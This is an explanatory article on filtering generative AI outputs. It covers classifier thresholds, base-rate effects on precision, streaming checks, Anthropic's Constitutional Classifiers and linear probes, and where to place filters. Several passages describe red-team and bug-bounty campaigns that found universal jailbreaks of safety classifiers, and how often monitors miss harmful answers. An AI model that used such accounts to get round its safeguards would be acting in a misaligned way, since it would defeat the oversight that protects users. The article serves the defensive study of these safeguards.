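# Filtering the outputs of generative AI, and how much remaining harm is acceptable

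## What it means to moderate a model's output after it is generated

Generative AI models are computer programs that learn patterns from large collections of text, images, sound or video and then produce new material of the same kind. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney run on them. Some of what the models produce can hurt people, such as working instructions for a crime, threats, encouragement to self-harm, or sexual images of a real person who never consented. Companies that run generative models therefore use post-hoc moderation, which means checking an output after the model has generated it and blocking, changing or otherwise acting on it if the check finds it harmful. They check mostly with automated classifiers and sometimes with human reviewers.

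No such check catches all harmful output, and in practice each one also blocks some harmless output. A company can usually reduce one of these errors only by accepting more of the other, so someone has to decide how much harm may get through, or whether any is acceptable at all.

### Training, request filters and output checks

A company has three main ways to keep harmful output from its users. The first is to train the model to decline harmful requests. Usually, people rate the model's answers and the company trains it further towards the answers they rated well, until it declines most requests for, say, help with a burglary. The second is to filter requests by checking the user's words before the model answers. The third is to check the output after the model generates it.

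Training changes the model itself, while filters are part of the product built around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with more than 100 contributing experts, makes this distinction between an AI model and an AI system. GPT-5 was a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. A company can tighten or loosen a filter without retraining the model.

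Output checks exist because training is unreliable. Bengio and colleagues found that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful behaviour, such as giving users instructions for crimes. A request filter helps, but it sees only the question, and an innocent question can draw a harmful answer while an alarming one can draw a refusal or a helpline number. An output check examines the answer itself, though this requires extra computation every time. Google's guidance for developers recommends output classifiers to catch harmful material that the model produces unintentionally. In *BELLS-O*, a comparison of 33 filtering systems, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) designed their test of output filters around cases where the model has already failed to refuse.

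Developers commonly stack these layers. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, where a solid part of one slice covers a hole in the next. As a hypothetical example, if a model gives in to 1 in 10 harmful requests, the output filter misses 1 in 20 harmful answers, and the two layers fail independently, then only 1 in 200 harmful requests will result in the user seeing a harmful answer. But an oddly worded exchange that confuses the model may well confuse the filter too, and then more harmful answers will get through than this calculation predicts.

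A "post-hoc" check can run before or after the user sees the model's output. OpenAI offers developers a service that returns moderation scores alongside the model's answer, and developers are supposed to look at the scores before showing the answer to anyone. If a developer streams the answer piece by piece, the scores arrive only when the whole text is complete, by which time the user may have read most of it.

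A check can also run much later, on stored conversations. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe a classifier they built for this purpose at the AI company Reflection. It scores logged requests and responses so that staff can choose which conversations to read. Such review comes too late to keep a user from seeing a response, but it can lead a company to suspend an account or fix a weakness.

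### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that scores a text, image or conversation for how likely it is to belong to a harmful category. It is usually a machine-learning model trained on many examples of harmful and harmless material. OpenAI's moderation service returns a number between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence. The number measures the classifier's confidence that the content belongs to the category, not how severe the content is. In OpenAI's own example, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, though few people would call the frame dangerous. Some services estimate severity separately. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, cites a Google service that scores text for both likelihood and severity.

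The operator picks a threshold and flags any output that scores above it. A flag means the output may break the rules, and it may lead to a block, a rewrite or human review. OpenAI advises developers not to treat its scores as automatic blocking decisions, and notes that a model's refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing to help with.

A miss, or false negative, is a harmful output that the filter fails to flag. A wrongful block happens when the filter flags a harmless output or request, which is a false positive, and the operator blocks it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested language models as moderators and gives an example of each error. Two models flagged a sentence in which the writer called coming out to their parents the hardest and most freeing thing they had ever done. Another model let through a demand that contained no slur but called for keeping disabled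 children out of public schools.

Several rates describe how often such errors happen. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the miss rate is the share it misses, so a recall of 95% means a miss rate of 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. The base rate is the share of all items in the traffic that are harmful before any filtering.

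Raising the threshold blocks fewer harmless items but misses more harmful ones, because the scores of the two groups overlap. Suppose a classifier gives 0.7 to a news report about a bombing and 0.6 to a veiled threat. A threshold of 0.65 blocks the report and misses the threat. Raising it to 0.75 lets the report through but still misses the threat, while lowering it to 0.55 catches the threat but still blocks the report. No threshold gets both right, so an operator filtering millions of items has to choose how many of each mistake to make.

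A classifier that separates harmful from harmless items more cleanly reduces the tradeoff between missed harm and false flags. In Hu's test, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of harmless items but missed 54% of harmful ones. Gemma-2-9B missed about as few harmful items as Llama but flagged only 27% of harmless ones. All three are small, older, general-purpose models, so their error rates are not good evidence of how current purpose-built filters perform.

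Operators often decide how many false flags they can tolerate, then set the threshold to match. Ovalle and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless items in their benchmark. Their own classifier then caught 78.6% of harmful requests and 93.2% of harmful responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model, caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the same limit, although it had nearly matched their classifier on requests by F1, a score that combines precision and recall at a single threshold (88.5% against 88.8%). Its scores bunched near 0 and 1, so a stricter threshold discarded many correct flags along with the false ones.

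### A worked example

Suppose a service produces 100 million outputs a day, one for each request. One in 10,000 is harmful, so each day there are 10,000 harmful outputs and 99,990,000 harmless ones. The filter flags 95% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

The filter catches 9,500 of the 10,000 harmful outputs and misses 500. It also flags 99,990 harmless outputs. Only 9,500 of the day's 109,490 flags are therefore correct, a precision of about 8.7%. More than ten harmless outputs are flagged for every harmful one, even though the filter leaves 99.9% of harmless outputs alone. If the service blocks every flagged output, it wrongly blocks 99,990 a day.

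The low precision comes from the base rate. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a dataset for detecting fraudulent websites, includes the general formula, where R is recall, F the false-positive rate and r the base rate:

precision = (R × r) ÷ (R × r + F × (1 − r))

With the numbers above, that is 0.000095 ÷ (0.000095 + 0.0009999), or 0.087. Recall and the false-positive rate stay where they are when the base rate changes, as long as the filter and the kind of material remain the same. Precision moves a great deal. Here is the same invented filter on the same volume of traffic, at three base rates:

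| Base rate | Harmful outputs | Caught | Missed | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 99,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 | 99,900 | 48.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 50,000 | 99,000 | 90.6% |

When 1 in 100 outputs is harmful, the filter looks excellent if judged by the share of its flags that are correct, but it lets through a hundred times as many harmful outputs as it does when 1 in 10,000 is harmful.

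The same effect appears in tests of real products. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a study commissioned by a software company, examined a commercial service that screens messages for fraud and abuse. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into handing over money or access), about half of them harmful, 95.7% of the service's flags were correct. If only 1% of messages were harmful, the measured rates would imply that about 18% of flags were correct, a share known as precision. The study's conservative bound, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%. The harmless test messages were deliberately hard, so ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false flags. Base rates are seldom known exactly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision across a plausible range of them, which seems like the minimum an operator should do.

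The invented filter's recall of 95% is within reach on clear-cut material. The best systems in the comparison by Waibl and colleagues detected 93–96% of harmful content, but the comparison left out borderline cases, which are common in real traffic. The false-positive rate of 0.1% is harder to vouch for. The comparison's output test contained 300 harmless items, and a filter with that rate would average less than one mistake on the whole set, so the test could not confirm it. A 5% limit like the one in the Reflection test would allow about five million false flags a day at the invented service. That might suit a team that reads only the highest-scoring logs, but it would be intolerable for automatic blocking.

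The operator could also move the threshold. If a higher setting lowers recall to 80% and the false-positive rate to 0.01%, the filter misses 2,000 harmful outputs a day and flags 9,999 harmless ones. If a lower setting raises recall to 99% and the false-positive rate to 1%, misses fall to 100 and false flags rise to 999,900. Hu's method for comparing such options is to weight each miss by how much worse it is than a false flag, then add the weighted misses to the false flags. On these numbers, the high threshold gives the lowest total if a miss is less than about 60 times as bad as a false flag. The original setting is best between about 60 and 2,250 times, and the low threshold is best above that. The method uses the same ratio for every miss, which is doubtful when some misses are insults and others are instructions for suicide.

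### Residual harm, exposure and risk

Residual harm is the harm done by outputs that get past every check. It depends on how many get past and how harmful each one is. People often discuss it in terms of the miss rate, harmful exposure or residual risk, but none of these measures residual harm itself.

For a given kind of material, the miss rate depends on the filter and not on the volume of traffic. At the hypothetical service it is 5%, and it would be the same if the service handled a thousandth of the traffic.

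Harmful exposure is the share of all requests that end with a harmful output on the user's screen. In this example, it is 500 in 100 million, or 5 per million. Exposure depends on the model, its users, the filter and when the filter runs. If the company retrained the model to produce a tenth as many harmful outputs, exposure would fall to 0.5 per million while the miss rate stayed at 5%, provided the remaining harmful outputs were no harder to spot. Precision would drop below 1%, because a flag is less likely to be correct when harmful outputs are rarer. If the company ran the same classifier only on stored logs, after delivery, all 10,000 harmful outputs would reach users, and exposure would be 100 per million, though the miss rate would still be 5%.

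Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Residual risk is a forecast of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, a company might estimate before launch that its filter will let through 500 mildly harmful outputs a day and contribute to one death in ten years. Residual harm is the harm that actually occurs. The death could happen in the first week or never, and a death in the first week would not by itself prove that the forecast was careless.

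Residual harm differs from exposure most in that it depends on severity. Suppose two services each have 100 million requests and 500 misses a day, giving both a harmful exposure of 5 per million. All 500 misses at the first service are crude insults, while the second has 490 insults and 10 sets of usable instructions for suicide, shown to people who asked for them in a crisis. If an insult counts as 1 unit of harm and a set of instructions as 1,000, the first service does 500 units of harm a day and the second 10,490, about 21 times as much. The weight of 1,000 is arbitrary and people will disagree about it, but any weight far above 1 gives a gap.

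A service can have lower exposure than another and cause more harm. A service that missed only those 10 sets of instructions would have an exposure of 0.1 per million, a fiftieth of that at the service that missed 500 insults, but would cause 20 times the harm.

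## How classifiers screen outputs

A company makes most of the decisions that determine a classifier's results before the classifier screens any outputs. The company writes a policy defining what counts as harmful, collects examples, labels them according to the policy, trains the classifier on them and sets a threshold for its scores. OpenAI's moderation service, which is free for developers, is a well-documented example.

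### From a written policy to a threshold

OpenAI defines each of the service's 13 categories in a sentence or two, which settles many borderline cases in advance. For example, abuse aimed at people for their religion or disability counts as hate, while abuse aimed at chess players counts as harassment. The sexual category excludes sex education. Most of the broad categories have a narrower version for worse material, such as harassment that includes a threat of violence.

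The company then needs examples of each category, and of harmless text that resembles it. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists de-identified text from real use, public data, expert labels and synthetic examples among its sources. OpenAI also uses active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose which unlabelled items people label next. Random sampling would be wasteful, because if 1 in 10,000 items is harmful, staff who labelled 100,000 random items would find only about ten harmful ones.

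Synthetic examples can correct a specific fault in a classifier. In 2022, Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI reported that an early classifier had picked up biases about demographic groups from its training data. To correct this, the team wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the blank with either a group of people, which made the sentence hateful, or an object such as a black blanket, which made it harmless. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the classifier's average score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure explained below.

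During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The classifier is not given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this kind of classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. If the company changes its policy, it has to retrain the classifier, and usually has to relabel examples first.

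Developers set the threshold last, using examples kept out of training, because a classifier usually does better on examples it has already seen. The threshold can go out of date. OpenAI warns developers that it plans to keep upgrading its moderation model, and that rules based on its scores may then need recalibration. Some companies let customers adjust the strictness. In Microsoft's tools for adding AI features to Windows programs, developers can set the maximum severity allowed in each of four content categories, with separate limits for requests and responses.

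### How accurate OpenAI's classifier is

OpenAI reports accuracy as the area under the precision-recall curve. The curve plots a classifier's precision against its recall at every possible threshold, and the area under it is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1.

Suppose a classifier ranks five texts by score, and the three harmful ones come first, second and fourth. As an operator lowers the threshold, the filter catches the first two harmful texts with a precision of 1 and the third with a precision of 0.75, because three of the four flagged texts are then harmful. The average of these three precisions, 0.92, is the area under the precision-recall curve. If the harmful texts had come first, third and fifth, the area would have been 0.76.

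These are OpenAI's results for text:

| Broad category | Area | Narrower category | Area |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Sexual | 0.950 | Sexual, involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Stated intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| | | Self-harm instructions | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening harassment | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening hate | 0.711 |
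| Illicit acts | 0.747 | Violent illicit acts | 0.725 |

Every narrow category scores below its broad one, and two of the lowest scores are for threats and self-harm instructions, where a miss can do serious damage. Part of the gap may come from the measure, the area under the precision-recall curve. A classifier that assigned scores at random would have an area about equal to the share of test items that were harmful, so about 0.05 if 5% were harmful and 0.5 if half were. Threatening harassment is rarer than harassment in general, so it would tend to score lower even if the classifier separated both from harmless text equally well.

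The tests are also old. OpenAI ran them when it released the model on September 26, 2024, and notes that they do not cover later datasets or models. Several of the public datasets it lists consist of human-written tweets, Reddit comments and forum posts. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifier judges chatbot answers in late 2026.

An operator also can't use the area to work out how many errors to expect at the threshold in use. *From Judgment to Interference*, a 2025 conference paper by Li, Sheng and colleagues, measures such errors for chatbot answers. In their test, OpenAI's service caught only 52.5% of the harmful answers, but 99.9% of the answers it flagged were harmful. These figures may slightly overstate the service's accuracy, because the researchers took some labels from a majority vote of three automated systems, one of which was OpenAI's.

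### Open models and policies supplied at run time

A developer can also download an open moderation model and run it on its own computers. Meta's Llama Guard set the pattern for these models in 2023, according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026). Llama Guard is a language model that receives a list of hazard categories and a conversation, then writes "safe" or "unsafe" and names any categories violated. A developer can replace the list, but *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) classes Llama Guard and most of its successors as fixed-category models because their judgments still depend largely on the categories they learned in training.

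One of those successors is Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) released in September 2025. It comes in three sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters (the internal values adjusted during training). It has a "controversial" label between safe and unsafe, which strict operators can treat as unsafe.

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open model that takes the developer's policy and the content to be checked each time it runs. The model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. A video game forum could write a rule about cheating and enforce it the same day, without collecting labelled examples. Moderators can also read the reasoning when they disagree with a verdict, although OpenAI cautions in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) that the reasoning may include invented content that does not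 reflect the policy.

This flexibility reduces accuracy and speed. In OpenAI's internal test of judging content against several policies at once, the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard got every label right for 46.3% of items, compared with 43.2% for GPT-5, a much larger general model. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model is too slow and expensive to run on everything. Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which OpenAI based the open model, has the same problem, so for subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content for it to judge. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power.

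Newer models are designed to keep this flexibility with less computation. The French company Mistral released one, Shieldstral, in August 2026. A developer writes the policy as a yes-or-no question, such as whether a text promotes violence. Without writing out any reasoning, Shieldstral compares the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" as its next word and converts them into a score between 0 and 1, so the developer can still set a threshold. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) explains that the model was trained partly on pairs of similar policies. A language model rewrote harmless text to break one policy in each pair but not the other, so Shieldstral had to learn to respond to the exact wording of the question. In Mistral's own tests, reported by Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues in *Shieldstral* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter model matched or beat much larger models with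 fixed categories.

Alibaba's *YuFeng-XGuard* (January 2026) combines the two approaches. Its prompt has a built-in list of categories, which a developer can adjust by adding a policy. PolicyLM-1.7B, which the safety company Musubi released in October 2026, reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe it as fast enough for live chat.

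It is less clear that models follow the policies they read. Zhang and colleagues gave models 1,000 conversations, each with a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average, and asked them to list every rule the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best overall, produced exactly the right list in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when some rules made exceptions to others, and 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model scored 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2%. A common error was matching keywords, which led models to treat a chatbot's mention of a forbidden claim as an endorsement.

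Listing exactly which rules a conversation breaks is much harder than deciding whether to block it. The average conversation broke about six rules, and a filter needs to detect only one of them to block it. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-safeguard about one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions beside it, its result on policies with exceptions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, though this requires a separate check for every rule. For now, an operator who adds an exception to a long policy should test whether the model applies it.

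### Checking an answer while the model writes it

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chat services show the tokens as they arrive. A filter that judges only complete answers would act after the user has already seen the text, so many newer filters judge the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway.

Part of an answer is harder to judge than the whole. Two paragraphs about the dangers of a drug may lead to advice on quitting or to a recipe, and a filter that checks only those paragraphs has to predict which will follow. Repeated checks also make a filter more likely to stop a harmless answer, because a single false flag is enough to stop it. Suppose a filter wrongly flags harmless text in 0.1% of checks, and its errors are independent. If it checks a 500-token answer after every token, it will wrongly stop about 39% of harmless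 answers. If it checks only after each of the answer's 25 sentences, it will wrongly stop about 2.5%. The real increase would be smaller, because neighbouring checks cover nearly the same text and their errors tend to occur together.

Li and colleagues trained a classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete answers. It wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless answers when it screened them whole, and 36.8% when it screened each answer as it was being generated. Screening during generation also raised the share of harmful answers it caught from 92.3% to 98.4%, but its overall score (the average of its F1 on harmful and on harmless answers) dropped from 92.8% to 78.6%.

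The researchers then labelled individual words in 29,000 answers and trained a new classifier to judge each token while also predicting whether the complete answer would be harmful. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless answers, caught 97.2% of harmful ones, and on average needed only the first 18% of an answer. Its training and test data came from the same collection, which gave it an advantage. The word labels were also rough, since the team counted every noun, verb and other content word in a harmful sentence as harmful.

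An operator can set a filter that checks an answer as it is generated to stop the answer only after flagging several tokens as harmful. As Li and colleagues raised the required number from one towards ten, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, and recall fell from about 99% to 91%. Waiting for more tokens also lets the user read more of a harmful answer before the filter stops it.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the user each sentence only after a filter has passed it. The filter checks one sentence while the model writes the next, so the user should notice little delay after the first sentence. Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of harmless ones at some point. That false-positive rate would be far too high for a general chatbot, though it would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

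The same tests show that filters built for complete answers can do badly on partial ones. On Yu and colleagues' test set, which includes models' written reasoning and answers, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 59% of harmless examples at some point. But results like this depend heavily on the test. On complete answers from the Safe-RLHF dataset, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 88.7% in Yu and colleagues' comparison but 45.2% in the published results collected in *Predict, Don't React* (2026).

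Frequent checks also require more computation when the filter is a separate language model. *PGuard* (2026) reduces this computation by using signals that the protected model already produces as it generates text, and it scores the text every ten tokens. Anthropic has adopted a version of this approach for its Claude models, and that system has the most detailed public record of testing.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

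Anthropic built Constitutional Classifiers to keep Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company worried most about universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards on nearly every question in a field. A novice would need reliable answers to many questions to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works only once is less dangerous.

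Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the first version in *Constitutional Classifiers*. Its "constitution" is a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not help with acquiring restricted chemicals. To create training data, the team had a language model without refusal training write questions and answers of both kinds, translated and paraphrased them for variety, and added many ordinary harmless conversations. When a new danger appears, Anthropic can amend the constitution and generate new training data from it.

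One classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer. At every token, the answer classifier produced a score predicting whether the complete answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer as soon as a score passed a threshold.

Anthropic tested two versions of this system in different ways. In the first test, 405 invited testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to defeat an early prototype. None of them found a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. A later version was practical to deploy, raising refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by 23.7%. In an automated test, it refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty programme, which paid people to break the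 first-generation system, found one universal jailbreak.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set out to make the system cheaper and harder to defeat. Their first step was an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and then keeps checking the answer with the request in view. This helps because an answer can look harmless on its own. "Go in by the back door after ten" could be advice to a party guest or to a burglar. In adversarial tests, people found serious weaknesses about half as often per attempt as they did with separate classifiers. The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run, because a larger model had to read every answer.

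The team reduced the compute required by screening in two stages. The first classifier uses little compute and checks every exchange, escalating suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that uses more. Since escalation does not block an exchange, many false flags are acceptable at the first stage. In the first two-stage design, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage, and compute fell to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used, though much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software. The first classifier still read every exchange and used about 77% of the remaining compute.

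### Linear probes and smoothing

The final design replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe, which hardly needs any computation of its own. As a language model processes each token, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, on the way to choosing the next token. These numbers carry information about the text so far. Normally the system discards them after use. A probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts it into a probability:

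p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, and W is a list of weights, one for each activation. W · ψ multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The constant b shifts the total up or down. Training the probe sets W and b using exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, and leaves the language model unchanged.

The total, W · ψ + b, is a raw score that can be any number. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z) converts it to a probability of harm between 0 and 1. A score of −4 becomes about 0.02, 0 becomes 0.5, and 2 becomes about 0.88.

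A probe adds very little computation because it reuses what the language model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

A single odd token can produce a high score in harmless text, and in a live system one high score is enough to trigger action. The team therefore smooths the scores. In training, it replaces each raw score z with the average of the last M scores:

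average at token t = (z at t + z at t−1 + … + z at t−M+1) ÷ M

The probe averages its scores over M = 16 tokens. Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 6. The high-scoring token alone would give a probability of harm of 0.998, but the average score is −3.4, which gives only 0.03, so the probe does not flag the text. If 12 of the 16 tokens score 3 and the other four score −4, the average is 1.25 and the probability is 0.78. Averaging over many more tokens worked worse. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives older scores gradually less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

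Partial text also complicates training. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so the harmless opening of a harmful answer carries the label "harmful". Ordinary training would push the probe to raise its score on such openings, even when harmless answers begin the same way. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's error in proportion to e raised to the token's smoothed score, so a token with a smoothed score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can therefore score a harmless opening low with almost no penalty, provided that it scores the harmful part high. It still incurs a severe penalty if it confidently flags something in a harmless exchange.

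On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier adversarial tests, the best probe let through about 1.4% of attacks. It did nearly as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone because they tended to make different mistakes.

In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and escalates those that pass a threshold. The Haiku-based classifier then scores each escalated exchange, and the final raw score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. For example, if the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −3, the final raw score is −0.8, or a probability of 0.31. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a mildly positive probe score.

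### Results in use and under attack

Anthropic tested the production system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, alongside the live service, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations were flagged for refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs:

| Design | Computing cost (separate classifiers = 100) | Test attempts | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
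|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Production system, with a probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The figure of 3.5 means that the new safeguards need 3.5% of the computing power that the older ones needed. According to Anthropic, they add roughly 1% to the computing power needed to run the model itself, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

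The fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates what the new design achieved. When the team rebuilt the older design with separate classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The 0.05% figure is the share of all traffic that the system flagged for refusal. Anthropic describes these as refusals of harmless queries, but some of the requests may have been harmful. Because it counts only flagged traffic, the figure also doesn't measure how many harmful answers the system missed.

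Evidence about what classifiers miss comes from adversarial testing. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 to people who could defeat the production system, and they spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. The testers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a serious weakness if it drew answers to more than five of them, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer, according to an automated grader. The testers found one such method, after 30 hours of work, and no method that drew answers to all eight.

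This is good evidence that the system is hard to defeat for skilled people with a few dozen hours to spend. It is weaker evidence that the production system is safer than earlier designs, because the comparison rests on a single discovery. If the production system were only as strong as the old separate classifiers, testers would find 3.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and they would still find one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as the two-stage system without a probe, they would find one or none about 48% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, but testers usually make many attempts at the same idea, so the real uncertainty is larger. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half of the questions between campaigns.

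Attackers with more skill or better tools may succeed where paid volunteers fail. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system that lacked a probe, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The definition of a serious weakness also excludes smaller leaks, such as a method that gets full answers to three of the eight questions. All eight questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, for which Anthropic can write a fairly clear list of restricted content. The tests don't measure how well the same design would catch harassment or encouragement to self-harm, where it is harder to specify what to restrict.

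## Where the filter sits and what follows a flag

A filter can screen the user's request, the model's response, or both. When it flags something, the operator can block the exchange, replace the response with a safer one, withdraw text already on the screen, or show the response with a warning. Software companies leave many of these choices to the developers who use their models. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of safeguards that run alongside models, Google's cloud platform offers five blocking thresholds for each of four kinds of harm, but developers cannot adjust its filter for child sexual abuse material.

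A request filter can stop an exchange before the model runs, but a response filter can act only after the model has written at least part of the answer.

### Comparing the placements

In *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, Hu, Park and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, compared the placements on the same set of conversations. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 English requests touching on sex, hate, violence and self-harm. The team sent each one to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with external filtering switched off, and annotators rated every request and response as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The team counted 618 requests and 46 responses as harmful, meaning medium or high, a far higher share than in ordinary traffic.

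The filter was Microsoft's own commercial service, set to block anything it rated medium or above. The main measure of benefit was usefulness, the share of all requests for which the user sees a harmless and relevant response.

| Filter placement | Useful responses | Harmful exposure | Harmful responses shown | Exchanges blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.00% | 3.68% | 46 | 0 | 0 |
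| Request only | 47.84% | 1.28% | 16 | 622 | 41 |
| Response only | 85.68% | 2.40% | 30 | 120 | 26 |
| Both | 45.84% | 0.96% | 12 | 651 | 65 |

The request filter was good at recognising harmful requests. Only 41 of the 622 requests it blocked were harmless. But the models declined or otherwise safely handled 581 of the 618 harmful requests, so blocking harmful requests mostly discarded harmless responses. Nine harmless requests drew harmful responses. One was only a statement that the thumbscrew was an early modern torture instrument, and GPT-4 replied with an account of crushed fingers that the annotators rated medium for violence.

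The response filter was much less accurate. It caught only 16 of the 46 harmful responses, and 104 of the 120 responses it blocked were harmless. It did better on usefulness because it blocked so much less. When the team counted only high-severity material as harmful and set the filter to match, the response filter blocked 1.8% of exchanges without catching any of the seven harmful responses. Seven is a small sample, but these were the worst responses in the test. Hu and colleagues note that the filter is oriented towards short, prompt-like text, so one built for long responses might do better.

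The 38-point gap in usefulness between response and request filtering overstates what most users would notice. A refusal counts as useful if it addresses the request, but a stock block notice never counts as useful. For someone who asked for hateful material, the difference may be between a considerate refusal and a curt one. Among the 632 harmless requests, response filtering blocked 4.1% and request filtering 6.5%, a gap of only 2.4 points. Some requests in the harmful group had ordinary purposes, though, such as one about fetish dating apps, and blocking those denies users legitimate help.

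### Choosing under an exposure ceiling

Hu and colleagues propose a rule for choosing between placements. The operator sets an exposure ceiling, which is the highest harmful exposure it will allow, rules out every configuration that exceeds it, and picks the most useful of the rest. For the three filter placements in the main test, the rule gives these results:

| Exposure ceiling | Best placement | Useful responses |
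|---|---|---:|
| 2.40% or higher | Response only | 85.68% |
| 1.28% to just under 2.40% | Request only | 47.84% |
| 0.96% to just under 1.28% | Both | 45.84% |
| Below 0.96% | None qualifies | – |

With a ceiling of 3%, for example, all three placements qualify and response filtering is the most useful. With a ceiling of 2%, response filtering no longer qualifies, and request filtering is slightly more useful than using both. With a ceiling of 0.5%, nothing qualifies, because 12 harmful responses in 1,250 conversations got past both checks. An operator who wanted a ceiling that low would need a better classifier, a stricter threshold or a safer model, or would have to withhold the service.

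The rule doesn't take into account whether a reduction in exposure is worth the loss of useful responses. Lowering the ceiling from 2.40% to 2.39% makes the operator switch from response filtering to request filtering, which prevents 14 more harmful responses but loses 473 more useful ones, or about 34 for each harmful response prevented. Switching from request filtering to both prevents another four harmful responses and loses another 25 useful ones, or about six for each. An operator might accept the second trade but reject the first. The researchers compared single settings, so testing more thresholds could reveal options in between.

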